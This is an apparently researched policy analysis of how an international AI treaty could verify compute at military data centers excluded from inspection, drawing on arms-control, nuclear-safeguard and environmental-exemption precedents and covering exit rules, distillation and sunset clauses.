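Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state actively concealing a site could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The 10,000 figure is based on one open study, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centers. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four misses are weak evidence for an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites than open researchers.

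Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts find and measure sites from public sources. They search images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, then compare the images with building permits and company statements. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate the cooling capacity, then use that to estimate the power available to the chips. The power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site declared at 50,000 H100-equivalents could hold 70,000 without analysts noticing.

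As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten had cited 15% for an earlier version. The database concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, so the capacity it misses is not necessarily hidden. But some large sites are hard to assess from above. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

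Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a building is in use. Epoch AI judged from an August 2026 image that one building at Horinger, China, was running, partly because moving fans had left colored streaks in the picture. This method does not require the owner's cooperation, so it is useful for checking a declaration.

A state that wants to hide a site has to conceal its heat and electricity use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that it could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data center inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart add that some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state may also be able to generate power covertly. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use enough electricity to disguise a large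 data center.

People are harder to conceal than equipment, since a large site needs electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers. A duty to declare makes their evidence more useful. An electrician rarely knows whether a training run is illegal, but can report a building full of AI chips, and the inspectorate can check the address against its list. Wasil and colleagues point to an American program that pays 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties to people who report securities fraud. Baker and colleagues consider such programs relatively simple but are unsure how well they would work against a state, because that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A secret military site would have a small, carefully chosen staff who would fear prison if they reported it.

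A duty to declare excluded sites makes even imperfect detection more useful. The other parties are unlikely to catch a short training run while it is under way, but an undeclared building may stand for years, and finding it once is enough to prove a violation.

### Checks at the fence

Inspectors can make some checks on a declared site without entering it. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States stationed inspectors outside a Soviet plant at Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside an American plant in Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk plant still made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned missile. The inspectors checked departing vehicles to make sure none carried a banned missile. The treaty allowed these checks for up to 13 years.

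Inspectors would pay more attention to deliveries at an excluded data center. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so the ministry's 50,000 chips would arrive in more than 800 tonnes of servers. Inspectors at the gate could weigh and scan trucks from the day the building opened and compare the deliveries with the declared chip count. They could also measure the power supply and count the cooling units from outside, and none of these checks would show them any screens, documents or code.

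The method is less reliable for chips than for missiles because chips, unlike missile stages, fit in a van. A van with a one-tonne payload could carry seven of these servers, or 56 chips. Bringing in 20,000 undeclared chips would take more than 350 trips, or fewer if workers removed the chips from the servers first. Inspectors would therefore need the right to stop small vehicles too, or at least a random sample of them. A military site also receives weapons, radios and encryption equipment that its owner would not want anyone to x-ray, so a separate building with its own gate would be much easier to monitor than a hall in the middle of a base.

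### Declared chemical and biological defense

Two treaties already require or ask states to report defensive military work. They have produced very different results.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, but only at a main small-scale facility or at one additional site limited to 10 kilograms a year. The state must declare a new facility's location and technical details at least 180 days before work begins, then report each year what it made and what it plans to make. Inspectors visit both kinds of facility. Laboratories may make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it, but this exception does not cover protective work. The treaty therefore requires more reporting on defensive military work than on civilian research at the same scale.

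The convention's declaration system has gaps. Members are also supposed to submit information on their protection programs each year, but some do not. The declaration rules for the most dangerous chemicals cover only those on a list, which did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020. An AI treaty that required states to declare only certain chip models would likewise miss new models until they were added.

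Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and later added a form on biodefense. The form asks for a program's goals and funding, and for details of its facilities, including location, laboratory space and staff. No inspectorate checks the answers. For most of the system's history, fewer than half of the members filed, and in recent years only a little over half have.

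States can file declarations that leave out secret programs. The Soviet Union took part in the Biological Weapons Convention's information exchange while it ran an enormous secret weapons program, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed secret American biodefense projects that were missing from the US forms. One was a small plant in Nevada, built to see how easily someone could make germ weapons from ordinary commercial equipment. The United States called the work defensive, but other members could not have learned about the plant from its declarations.

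A declared but excluded data center would resemble a biodefense laboratory more than a chemical one, because routine inspectors could not go inside. Outsiders would still have better evidence than they do for biology, because 50,000 AI chips need a substation and only a few companies can make them, while a dangerous microbe can grow in a small room with an ordinary power supply. Negotiators could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit on the number of facilities. A state allowed only one or two excluded sites would find it harder to explain an extra building than a state allowed hundreds.

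### The target-list objection

The main objection to declaration is that an enemy could use a list of secret military sites to choose what to bomb. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes this as a general problem of arms control, because the information that shows a state is complying can also expose its weaknesses. Data centers are especially vulnerable, since an attack on the transformers or cooling system can shut down the whole site.

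Iran's March 2026 drone strikes on three Amazon data centers, one of them in Bahrain, suggest that secrecy may offer little protection. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) reports that Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) adds that the Guard later issued a target list of dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American firms.

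Iran attacked data centers without the help of a treaty declaration. The locations of large sites are mostly public already, and a rival with satellites would gain little from having them declared. But the attacks also support part of the objection, because Iran had to work out or guess which data centers served the US military, and a declaration would have confirmed it. Disclosing that a site is military may therefore put its owner in more danger than disclosing its address.

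The usual reply is that the parties could keep the list confidential, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with site diagrams under START I. If no one leaked the list, this would protect Party A from armed groups and states outside the treaty. It would not protect Party A from its main rival, which would receive the list as a party to the treaty. Disclosure is also riskier for data centers than for missile silos, because silos are built to survive an attack and most data centers are not.

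Party A could limit what even its rivals learn. It would write an entry for each site, add a long random number and run the result through a hash function, a calculation that produces a short code from which no one can recover the original text. It would then hand over only the codes and the total number of excluded chips. If a rival later asked about a building, Party A would reveal that entry and its random number. The rival could repeat the calculation and confirm that the building had been on the list from the start. The random number prevents rivals from calculating codes for every suspicious building in advance and looking for matches.

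Party A could abuse this arrangement by writing an entry for every warehouse in the country, so the treaty would have to limit the number of entries. The other parties could also check a site only if they already had a building to ask about. The codes are a reasonable choice for smaller sites, where secrecy still offers real protection. A rival may not know that a site with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents exists, so the objection to publishing its address is strongest there, but outsiders are also least likely to find such sites for themselves. Party A would have little reason to withhold the address of a campus with 500,000 H100-equivalents.

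The danger of attack could discourage relabeling. If Party A declared the firm's campus as a military site, the firm would have to consider how its customers and insurers would react if the list leaked. A firm that wanted only to avoid inspectors might decide that the label was not worth the risk. The deterrent would be weaker in a country that felt safe from attack, or if the government promised to cover the losses.

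### True declarations of commercial sites

A declaration can be accurate in every figure and still cover a commercial site. Suppose the firm uses 90% of the campus's chip-hours to train its commercial model, and Party A excludes the whole campus. Party A correctly reports the address, the firm's name, the 500,000 H100-equivalents and the power capacity. The satellite images and chip deliveries match the declaration, and the national account leaves no unexplained chips.

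Public records would not necessarily reveal this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and Epoch AI sometimes cannot determine who rents a data center even when it has measured the site well. The other parties would at least know that Party A had excluded one of its largest campuses, and they could ask why. Party A could answer that the campus serves the defense ministry, though only 10% of the campus's work is for the ministry.

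## Inspection of models and chips that leave an excluded site

Even if Party A declares its campus truthfully, the firm can still sell the model it trains there, and that sale is usually the reason for relabeling. An exit rule would prohibit anyone from selling or commercially deploying a model from an excluded site until the state had declared the model's training and inspectors had examined the model. Chips that left the site would return to normal monitoring.

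Under this rule, nobody has to decide at the start whether a training run is military. A ministry that never sells its model loses nothing, but a firm that wants customers only postpones inspection by training at an excluded site. If Party A's firm trains for 90 days on its 450,000 H100-equivalents at $2 per chip-hour, it will spend about $1.9 billion on computing. If the exit inspection then shows that the run broke the treaty's limit, the firm can't sell the model. The rule also covers honest changes of plan, such as when a ministry later decides to license a military model.

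The drawback is that inspection comes after training. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors approve sizable training runs in advance, because a model may be dangerous even if it is never sold. Critics of the EU AI Act make a similar complaint about military systems that move into civilian use. A treaty would therefore still need to limit how much computing power it excludes.

### What counts as leaving

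An operator can make money from a model without moving it off the excluded site, since customers can send it questions over a network. The rule should therefore depend on who uses the model as well as where it is stored.

| What leaves | When inspection applies | What the state has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model | Before the first sale or license | Records of the whole training run |
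| A copy saved partway through training | Before the first sale or license | Records up to the point of the copy |
| A fine-tuned version | Before the first sale or license | Records of the original training and the fine-tuning |
| Answers sent to paying customers | Before the first customer has access | The same records as for a sale |
| Chips | Before they leave the site | Serial numbers, destination and access to a sample |

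Under the second row, the ministry can protect its secrets if the classified data was added only at the end of training, because the firm could then sell an earlier copy and show inspectors the unclassified training that produced it. If classified data was used from the beginning, the state would have to choose between keeping the secret and selling the model.

Inspectors would also need some assurance that Party A did not write the records after training. During training, Party A could regularly give the other parties hashes of its logs and saved copies of the model, which would not reveal their contents. Party A could not later replace those records unnoticed, though it could have falsified them from the start. Inspectors could check for false records by rerunning parts of the training, but this method still has unsolved problems. If records were missing, the model should stay off the market,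 because otherwise a firm could benefit from losing them.

Some checks need only the finished model. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires testing how much a model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it before large-scale deployment. Inspectors could run such tests on a former military model even if its training records were incomplete, but a good result would not prove that the training had been legal.

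The main risks with chips are that some disappear on the way out or come back altered. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip registry with random inspections for tampering. Suppose the ministry releases all 50,000 H100s in its hall and has altered 1,000 of them to falsify future reports. If inspectors could recognize the alteration, they would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one altered chip by examining 50 at random, and over a 99% chance by examining 250. Neither inspection would show what the chips had computed while they were in the hall.

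### Paragraph 14 of the nuclear safeguards agreement

Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons (INFCIRC/153) already contains an exit rule. The NPT forbids these states to make nuclear explosives but allows other military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine reactors. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023), the committee that negotiated the agreement included paragraph 14 because it had to provide for such uses.

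A state that wants to use the paragraph must first tell the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that the activity breaks no promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into nuclear explosives while it is outside safeguards. The state and the agency then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards lapse "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity" and resume as soon as it returns to peaceful use. The state must also keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.

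The arrangement needs the agency's agreement, but only on matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. The agency doesn't approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. An AI treaty could divide the information the same way. Party A would report how many chips it had withheld and whether it had sent any models abroad, but not what its analysts did with them.

An AI treaty should not copy one limitation of Paragraph 14, which restores safeguards from the day the material returns but doesn't require an account of what happened to it while it was outside them. That is tolerable for uranium, because inspectors can measure what comes back and compare it with what went in. They can't make that comparison for a model that didn't exist when the exclusion began, and they can learn little about its training from its file. If inspection started only on the day of release, the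 training would never be inspected.

INFCIRC/153 also requires the agreement to provide for safeguards to apply again to exempted material if a state wants to process or store it together with safeguarded material. Party A's campus would need a similar clause, because the ministry's hall stands next to the firm's. Inspection would then cover excluded chips that joined a cluster in the open halls and any excluded model that someone copied onto the firm's servers.

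### The Australian submarine arrangement

No state has yet completed an arrangement under paragraph 14. The main test is Australia, which plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. In June, the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026) described the consultations with the IAEA as ongoing. The consultations covered the new submarine facilities and the structure of the material balance area, the zone for which inspectors add up the nuclear material that enters and leaves. The mission had listed the same topics in November 2025.

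IAEA inspectors have already visited relevant locations in Australia and taken environmental samples. The AUKUS partners promise that the agency will be able to confirm, at every stage of the submarines' lives, that no one has diverted declared material. The arrangement has to specify how the agency would do this while a submarine is at sea.

The two sides had still not agreed by September 10, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). In that statement, Britain answered objections from China, which has repeatedly put the project on the agenda of the IAEA's Board of Governors. Britain rejected suggestions that the partners would bypass the Board and said that the finished arrangement would go to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board would have to approve it. The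 Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026) lists separate statements on naval reactors in Australia, Brazil and South Korea at the Board's meeting on November 18.

South Korea may become the second test of the same provision. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported in September that South Korea had formally asked to begin consultations under it. The country plans to use uranium enriched to less than 20%, according to 함's *한국 핵추진잠수함에 IAEA 첫 긍정 평가”... 협력에 ‘만족’, 남은 과제는?* (2026). In its first report on the plan, published on November 19, the IAEA expressed satisfaction with South Korea's cooperation so far, but the arrangement still has to be negotiated. Submarine fuel can go uninspected for long periods during missions, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, wants an "ironclad guarantee" against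 diversion, as BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026) reported.

AUKUS dates from 2021, and the terms for Australia are still unsettled five years later. The delay matters little while the submarines are years from service, but an AI firm could train, sell and retire several models in that time. The terms for inspecting models and chips that leave an excluded site would therefore have to be in the treaty from the start, not in separate arrangements that each state negotiates later. The first case may also shape later ones. InDepthNews warns that the Australian and Brazilian programs could encourage other states, such as Japan, to seek nuclear submarines.

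### Permanent transfers in the spent fuel convention

The 1997 Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste has a simpler exit rule. It does not cover material in military programs unless the state chooses to declare it, but it applies once the state permanently transfers the material to exclusively civilian programs and manages it there.

Those conditions suit waste, which usually stays where a state puts it, but a state could easily avoid them with AI models. A ministry could license a model to a firm for two years and call the transfer temporary, or keep using the model itself so that the program was never exclusively civilian. An AI treaty should apply the exit rule to any commercial use, however brief, even if the army also uses the model.

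The convention is also a weak precedent for enforcement. It concerns safety, and its members review one another's national reports at meetings instead of sending inspectors. An AI treaty could borrow its idea that military origin stops mattering once material enters civilian use, but would need its own means of checking compliance.

### Matching public models to reported training runs

An exit rule works only if the other parties notice when a model has left an excluded site. Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to do this as part of a larger proposal for chips that can produce trustworthy reports about their own use. Developers would report their training runs, including verified facts such as the amount of computing, the number of parameters and the safety tests. They could also prove that a run met a requirement without publishing the exact figures. Observers would then check that every publicly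 available model corresponds to a reported run.

If Party A's firm launched a model that matched no report, the other parties would have evidence of a violation without having entered the campus. The firm could hardly sell the model in secret, so it would have to make that evidence public.

Matching is easiest when a developer publishes the model's file, because anyone can compare it with the reported one. Most customers of a commercial service see only the model's answers. Aarne and Petrie regard running the service on the reporting chips as the strongest check. Observers could also compare the service's behavior and performance with those of a verified copy. This gives weaker assurance, because a firm might report a legal model and serve a slightly better illegal one that behaves much like it.

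If every public model matches a reported run, observers can infer that none of them came directly from an unreported one. Aarne and Petrie also conclude that a significant unreported run is then unlikely to have happened. This conclusion assumes that developers want to release any model they spend a lot to train, so it doesn't hold for an intelligence agency, which may not want to publish anything. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that reports from some data centers can't rule out secret training at others.

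### Models trained on an excluded model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A firm could keep the teacher at an excluded site, use it to generate a large amount of text, and train a student on that text in an open data center. The student would match a reported training run, and every figure in the report could be true.

The amounts of computation are modest. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the ministry's hall could produce a trillion tokens in under six hours at the efficiency assumed earlier for running models. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on them once would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The draft by Scher and colleagues would permit a run of that size with advance approval.

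Limits on the hall's network connection wouldn't prevent this, because they still let text through. A trillion tokens take up roughly four terabytes, which could fit on one storage drive or pass through a connection of about four megabits per second in 90 days.

A treaty could extend the exit rule to any model trained on a substantial amount of text from an excluded model. Inspectors at the open site would see the new model's training data and could ask where it came from. If a model had written the data, the firm would have to name that model and show that it had passed inspection. The firm might lie, and inspectors often can't tell which model wrote a passage, or whether a person did. But the firm would find it hard to pass off a trillion tokens of unexplained text as the work of employees. The rule would also need to set a minimum amount of excluded-model text, so that a few military reports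 on the public internet didn't bring every later model under it.

A distilled student is often weaker than its teacher, especially if it is much smaller, so distillation usually lets the firm recover only part of what it spent on the excluded run. The student may still be very valuable if the treaty forbids competitors from training anything like the teacher.

### Staff who move to commercial projects

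An engineer who leaves an excluded site still knows which methods worked there. In 90 days, the ministry could run nearly 40,000 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each on its 50,000 H100-equivalents. A firm whose staff had seen the results could train a better commercial model at an open site without copying any files.

No exit inspection can recover what staff have learned. Nuclear safeguards track uranium and plutonium, but not the knowledge of the physicists who have worked with them. A treaty could require a waiting period before staff moved to a commercial project, or forbid them to work on excluded and commercial projects at the same time. Either rule would be hard on small countries with few specialists, and employees could still talk to each other.

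The damage is limited, however, because the firm's new model would still have to go through open training, under the same restrictions as its competitors' models. The firm would get more ability from each permitted FLOP, but it could not use the engineer's knowledge to hide a forbidden run at an inspected site.

### Frontier models that a firm keeps for itself

The exit rule is weakest when a firm has no plan to release the model. Aarne and Petrie mention this case but expect it to become less likely if training costs keep rising, because companies would not want to spend so much on a model they couldn't deploy publicly.

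But a firm doesn't have to release a model to profit from it. It can use the model to write software, design products or improve its next model, and the gains might cover the cost of training. Treaty drafters therefore can't assume that firms will release every expensive model.

Suppose 5,000 employees each have the model process 100 million tokens a day, mostly through automated agents. Under the same assumptions as before, this would occupy about 6,000 H100-equivalents, or 12% of the ministry's hall. The firm would sell the resulting products, and no product on the market would have to correspond to an entry in the list of training runs.

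Negotiators could define commercial deployment to include a firm's use of a model in its own business. The firm's employees could then use an excluded model only for the ministry's work until inspectors had examined its training. Access logs would be the best evidence of a violation, but they would be inside the excluded site. If 5,000 employees broke the rule, there would at least be many potential witnesses. A team of 50 researchers with security clearances would be much easier to keep quiet. The team could use the excluded model to design the firm's next commercial product, which the firm would then train at an open site and declare in full.

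## Sunset and review clauses

An exit rule applies only when something leaves the site, so a firm that keeps its model on site can use it for years without giving inspectors a reason to examine it. A treaty may therefore also need an end date for the exclusion. A sunset clause ends an exclusion on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the exclusion but leaves it in force in the meantime.

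### Who has to act, and what happens if nobody does

Governments miss deadlines, and committees that cannot agree often decide nothing. The default outcome therefore matters at least as much as the length of the term.

| Arrangement | Burden of proof | If nobody acts | Result for Party A's campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | None, since no argument can extend the term | The exclusion ends | Inspectors enter on the set date |
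| Renewal by the state itself | On the state, which only has to convince itself | The exclusion ends | Party A signs a new order every year |
| Renewal with others' consent | On the state, which has to convince the other parties | The exclusion ends | Party A has to justify closing a campus that is 90% commercial |
| Review without expiry | On the parties that want to end the exclusion | The exclusion continues | The campus stays closed until enough parties agree to open it |

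Party A could get around automatic expiry, seemingly the strictest option, by moving the ministry's work to another building and claiming a new exclusion there. Automatic expiry also ends exclusions whether or not they are still justified, and an intelligence agency's data can still be sensitive after the expiry date. It suits temporary needs best, such as a wartime increase in excluded computing.

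NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI in national security, contains both a sunset clause and a review clause. Agency heads may make exceptions to its rule on ending contracts with uncooperative companies, but each exception can last no more than a year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense reports that this provision allows a waiver for the NSA's use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The memorandum has no rule on renewal, so an agency head could probably grant a second exception the day the first ran out. No exception can reach the one-year limit before June 2027, so it is too early to know whether agencies will treat it as a real deadline. The memorandum requires only an annual review of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which would stay in force if the Pentagon skipped the review.

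The draft by Scher and colleagues has a much shorter deadline. An urgent change to its thresholds lapses after 30 days, and the old rule returns, unless the executive council approves the change. This puts the burden on whoever wants the change to last.

A treaty could apply the same mechanism to exclusions. Party A could close a site to inspectors immediately in an emergency, and they would return after 30 days unless the other parties agreed to a longer closure. The treaty would also have to bar repeat claims, which the draft does not do for threshold changes. Otherwise Party A could keep the site closed by making a new claim every 30 days.

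### Nine exemptions for Groom Lake

In American hazardous waste law, the government that benefits from an exemption also renews it. The president may exempt a federal site from the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act if he finds this to be in the country's "paramount interest". Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 6961*, an exemption lasts at most a year, and the president must make a new determination to grant another. Every January he must report the past year's exemptions to Congress, with his reasons.

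Willard's *Environmental law and national security* describes the best-known case. Workers at Area 51, a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued to make the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspect it for hazardous waste. The EPA inspected the site, but the report was classified. A court found that this conflicted with the law's disclosure rules and ordered the agency to declassify the report or seek an exemption. President Clinton granted a one-year exemption on September 29, 1995, in a determination published in the Federal Register (1995).

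Clinton renewed the exemption every September through 2000. President Bush reported the last of these renewals to Congress in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the United States Air Force Operating Location* (Bush, 2001), then issued three of his own. One, in the Federal Register (2001), is dated September 18, 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. The last, in the Federal Register (2003), was the ninth determination with almost the same wording. The reasons hardly changed either. Bush (2003) and Bush (2004), in *Message to the Congress*, explain in identical sentences that the information is classified and that disclosing it would harm national security.

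The president did not have to convince anyone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008) notes that none of the environmental laws with such exemptions sets criteria for granting them, and the appeals court in the Groom Lake case left the meaning of "paramount interest" to the president. The yearly deadline may still have discouraged casual claims, since each claim required a presidential decision and a report to Congress. Willard found that presidents had rarely used the waste-law exemption.

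The Groom Lake exemption was also narrower than an exclusion from inspection, because it covered only rules that would force the government to disclose classified information to unauthorized people. The site still had to meet its other duties under waste law, and EPA staff had already been inside. Renewing a complete ban on inspectors nine times would therefore be more serious.

In a 2022 records request, *1994-1997 EPA Reports on Area 51 / Groom Lake / Nellis*, Phelan observes that the government has published no renewal since 2003. It may have decided that it no longer needed one. According to the determinations, no law would require the disclosure of classified information even without an exemption. A related lawsuit against the Air Force had failed because much of the evidence was classified, and the government's privilege to withhold state secrets does not expire after a year. An AI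 treaty would therefore need to specify that inspectors may enter when an exclusion ends, whatever other secrecy rights the state claims. Otherwise Party A could let the exclusion lapse and still keep inspectors out.

A state that renews its own exemption can also lengthen it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary exempted some Navy sonar exercises from the law protecting marine mammals for six months in June 2006, then for two years in January 2007. A bill introduced in Congress in 2007 would have limited future military exemptions to six months unless Congress extended them. But presidents still set one-year terms on their own authority. *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (Trump, 2026) exempts the training from water pollution rules until April 20, 2027.

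### Yearly consent for methyl bromide

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a long record of exemptions that need other countries' consent. One of the chemicals is methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, buildings and stored food. Industrialized countries were due to phase it out in 2005, except for uses the treaty's members accepted as critical. Under the test quoted in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a country must determine that doing without the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and that users have no feasible alternative.

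American users have to apply by September 15 each year, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, and the government reviews their applications before it seeks authorization. A technical committee then evaluates the countries' nominations, and the members decide. The Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) lists approvals as specific as 40.854 tonnes for American dry-cured ham, 9.3 tonnes for Japanese hot peppers and 0.914 tonnes for American research on eggplants.

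Even so, the early totals were large. Down To Earth (2004) reported exemptions totalling more than 15,100 tonnes for 2005 and, with provisional approvals, more than 14,700 tonnes for 2006. The Ozone Secretariat lists a single critical use for 2025, 2.85 tonnes for Canadian strawberry runners (young plants), a fall of more than 99.9% from 2005. These figures exclude gas available from existing stocks, so actual use may have been higher.

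Methyl bromide for quarantine, which keeps pests from crossing borders with traded goods, needs no yearly nomination, and its use has not fallen the way critical use has. Review probably explains part of the difference. A critical use qualified only while it had no feasible alternative, so each new alternative gave the other members a reason to reduce an exemption. A new alternative has no such automatic effect on the quarantine exemption. Distributors in the United States have to report quarantine use and keep records, but reporting does not end the exemption.

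The two kinds of use also differ in ways unrelated to review. The North American Plant Protection Organization attributes the quarantine exemption to the gas's critical role in stopping invasive species. An exporter may have to use methyl bromide because the destination country requires it, whereas a farmer can decide alone to switch to another method. Yearly review also achieved little at first, as the 2006 total was only about 3% below the 2005 total. The steep fall required both alternatives and a procedure that took them into account, and the totals cannot show how much each contributed.

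Military computing may be closer to quarantine in this respect, because a ministry's demand for it is likely to grow. But a treaty could still adopt the test and require a yearly review of whether the state has a feasible alternative to exclusion, such as a separate hall or a way for inspectors to work without seeing secrets. As these alternatives improved, fewer sites would qualify for exclusion. Party A's campus would probably fail at the first renewal, since the ministry could move its 10% into a separate hall.

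A treaty that reviewed some kinds of exclusion but not others would also encourage relabeling. If military training needed yearly consent but cyber defense did not, Party A's firm could avoid the requirement by claiming its model was for cyber defense.

### A one-year term and a 23-day run

If the ministry's hall began a 23-day run of 10^26 FLOP on the first day of a one-year exclusion, the firm would have the model about 11 months before the renewal came up, and the hall could complete 15 such runs within the year. Monthly renewal would still leave time for one. The whole campus is ten times as fast, so it could finish a run in about 2.3 days, and no committee could meet that often.

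Inspecting chips after an exclusion expires will not reveal whether they were used to train a forbidden model. A sunset clause is therefore of little use for detecting past training unless the state has to keep records from the exclusion period.

The START I arms treaty offers a precedent. Scher and colleagues note that the parties had to share almost all the sensor data that missiles transmitted during flight tests, along with the playback equipment and formatting information needed to interpret it. This let each side check a missile's performance after the test.

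For AI, the state could keep the records under seal at the site, and the treaty would specify when reviewers may open them. The table estimates how much data the ministry's hall would produce in a year. It assumes one 16-byte reading per chip per minute, 10,000 jobs a day at 200 bytes each, a daily copy of a trillion-parameter model, and a dataset of 15 trillion tokens.

| Record | Size for one year | What it can show | When reviewers open it |
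|---|---|---|---|
| Chip activity and data traffic between chips | 0.4 terabytes | Whether many chips worked together for days | At every renewal |
| List of jobs, users and chips assigned | Under 1 gigabyte | Who ran the largest jobs | At every renewal, with agents' names hidden |
| Saved copies of the model | 730 terabytes | How training progressed | Only after a suspicious finding |
| Training data | 60 terabytes | What the model learned from | Only after a suspicious finding |

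All the records would fit on about 40 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, so storage cost doesn't justify deleting them. The most sensitive records are also the largest, and reviewers would seldom need them.

Since training needs much faster connections than inference, a month of constant, heavy traffic among thousands of chips would suggest a large training run. But reviewers would need the job list, and probably the related contracts, to tell whether the run was commercial.

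### Review from outside the site

At renewal, a reviewer can compare the state's earlier claim with what has happened since, which nobody can do at the first application. Suppose Party A told the other parties its ministry would keep the hall's chips busy 40% of the time, mostly during office hours. A sealed electricity meter outside the building could show whether it did. If the hall drew full power day and night for 23 days in March, the ministry would have to explain why. A military exercise might account for it, and the reviewer could check whether one took place.

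The chip register in the draft by Scher and colleagues would add about four snapshots a year. Reviewers could compare the snapshots with deliveries and the hall's power use. They could also ask for purchase orders and leases, with the names of intelligence targets blacked out.

Reviewing a run a year later also helps if it had no settled purpose when it began, because the purpose is often clear by then. If the model was for the ministry's analysts, they should be using it, and the ministry should have budgeted for the chips to run it. A commercial product would probably have customers. If the firm kept the model for its own engineers, reviewers would have to rely on the job list and on employees willing to talk.

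Sunset and review clauses do not stop a dangerous run while it is under way. They make relabeling riskier for the people who would have to sign the next application, but only if the penalty is worse than losing the renewal. A state that has finished its forbidden model no longer needs the exclusion and might willingly reopen the site. The treaty should therefore let reviewers examine the records after the exclusion has ended, and it should set penalties such as a smaller allowance for the state's other excluded sites.

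### Deleted and missing records

Party A could delete the records, or keep false ones from the start, which hashes would not reveal. Meters on the power supply and network cables would be a better source, provided both sides had tested the meters before the hall opened. Party A might still run a hidden cable around a meter, so inspectors would have to check the building before they lost access to it.

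Where the records are stored also matters, because Party A could destroy them if it alone held them, and a spy might steal them if a foreign body held them. Party A and the foreign body could each keep a copy, encrypted with a key split between them so that neither could read the records alone. Party A could then block a review only by withholding its half of the key, which the treaty could treat the same way as missing records.

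Records can also go missing without anyone conspiring to hide them. Two EPA officials described the Groom Lake inventory and inspection report in court declarations in the 1990s. When Phelan asked for the documents in 2022, the EPA's final answer was "No Records". Another agency may have them, but that wouldn't help an inspector with a deadline.

If there is a gap in the records, reviewers could assume that the chips spent the missing time on forbidden training, and ask Party A to prove otherwise. The ministry's hall can perform about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP in an hour, so under the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the treaty could allow five missing hours a year. The hall could perform about four times the limit in a missing day, and 30 times in a missing week. An honest ministry with a broken recorder might lose its exclusion under this rule, but it could protect itself by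 installing a second recorder, which would cost very little compared with the chips.

The records have to outlast the exclusion, because witnesses often come forward only after changing jobs. Ten years would be reasonable. Britain gave Parliament details of its past withdrawals from nuclear safeguards about ten years after refusing to publish them, which suggests that some secrets lose their value in that time. Model copies and training data may stay sensitive for longer, so Party A would want strict limits on who could open them even after ten years.

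### Short terms at long-lived facilities

Armed forces plan buildings to be used for decades, and a commander might reasonably object to a site whose legal status is in doubt every year. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon made a similar argument about environmental law, saying that the time limits on most exemptions did not fit ongoing or recurring training. Congress's auditors found in 2008 that environmental rules had led the armed forces to cancel, delay or alter some exercises. But the data did not show that this had hampered readiness overall, and the auditors judged that the Pentagon had not made a sound case for the further exemptions it wanted.

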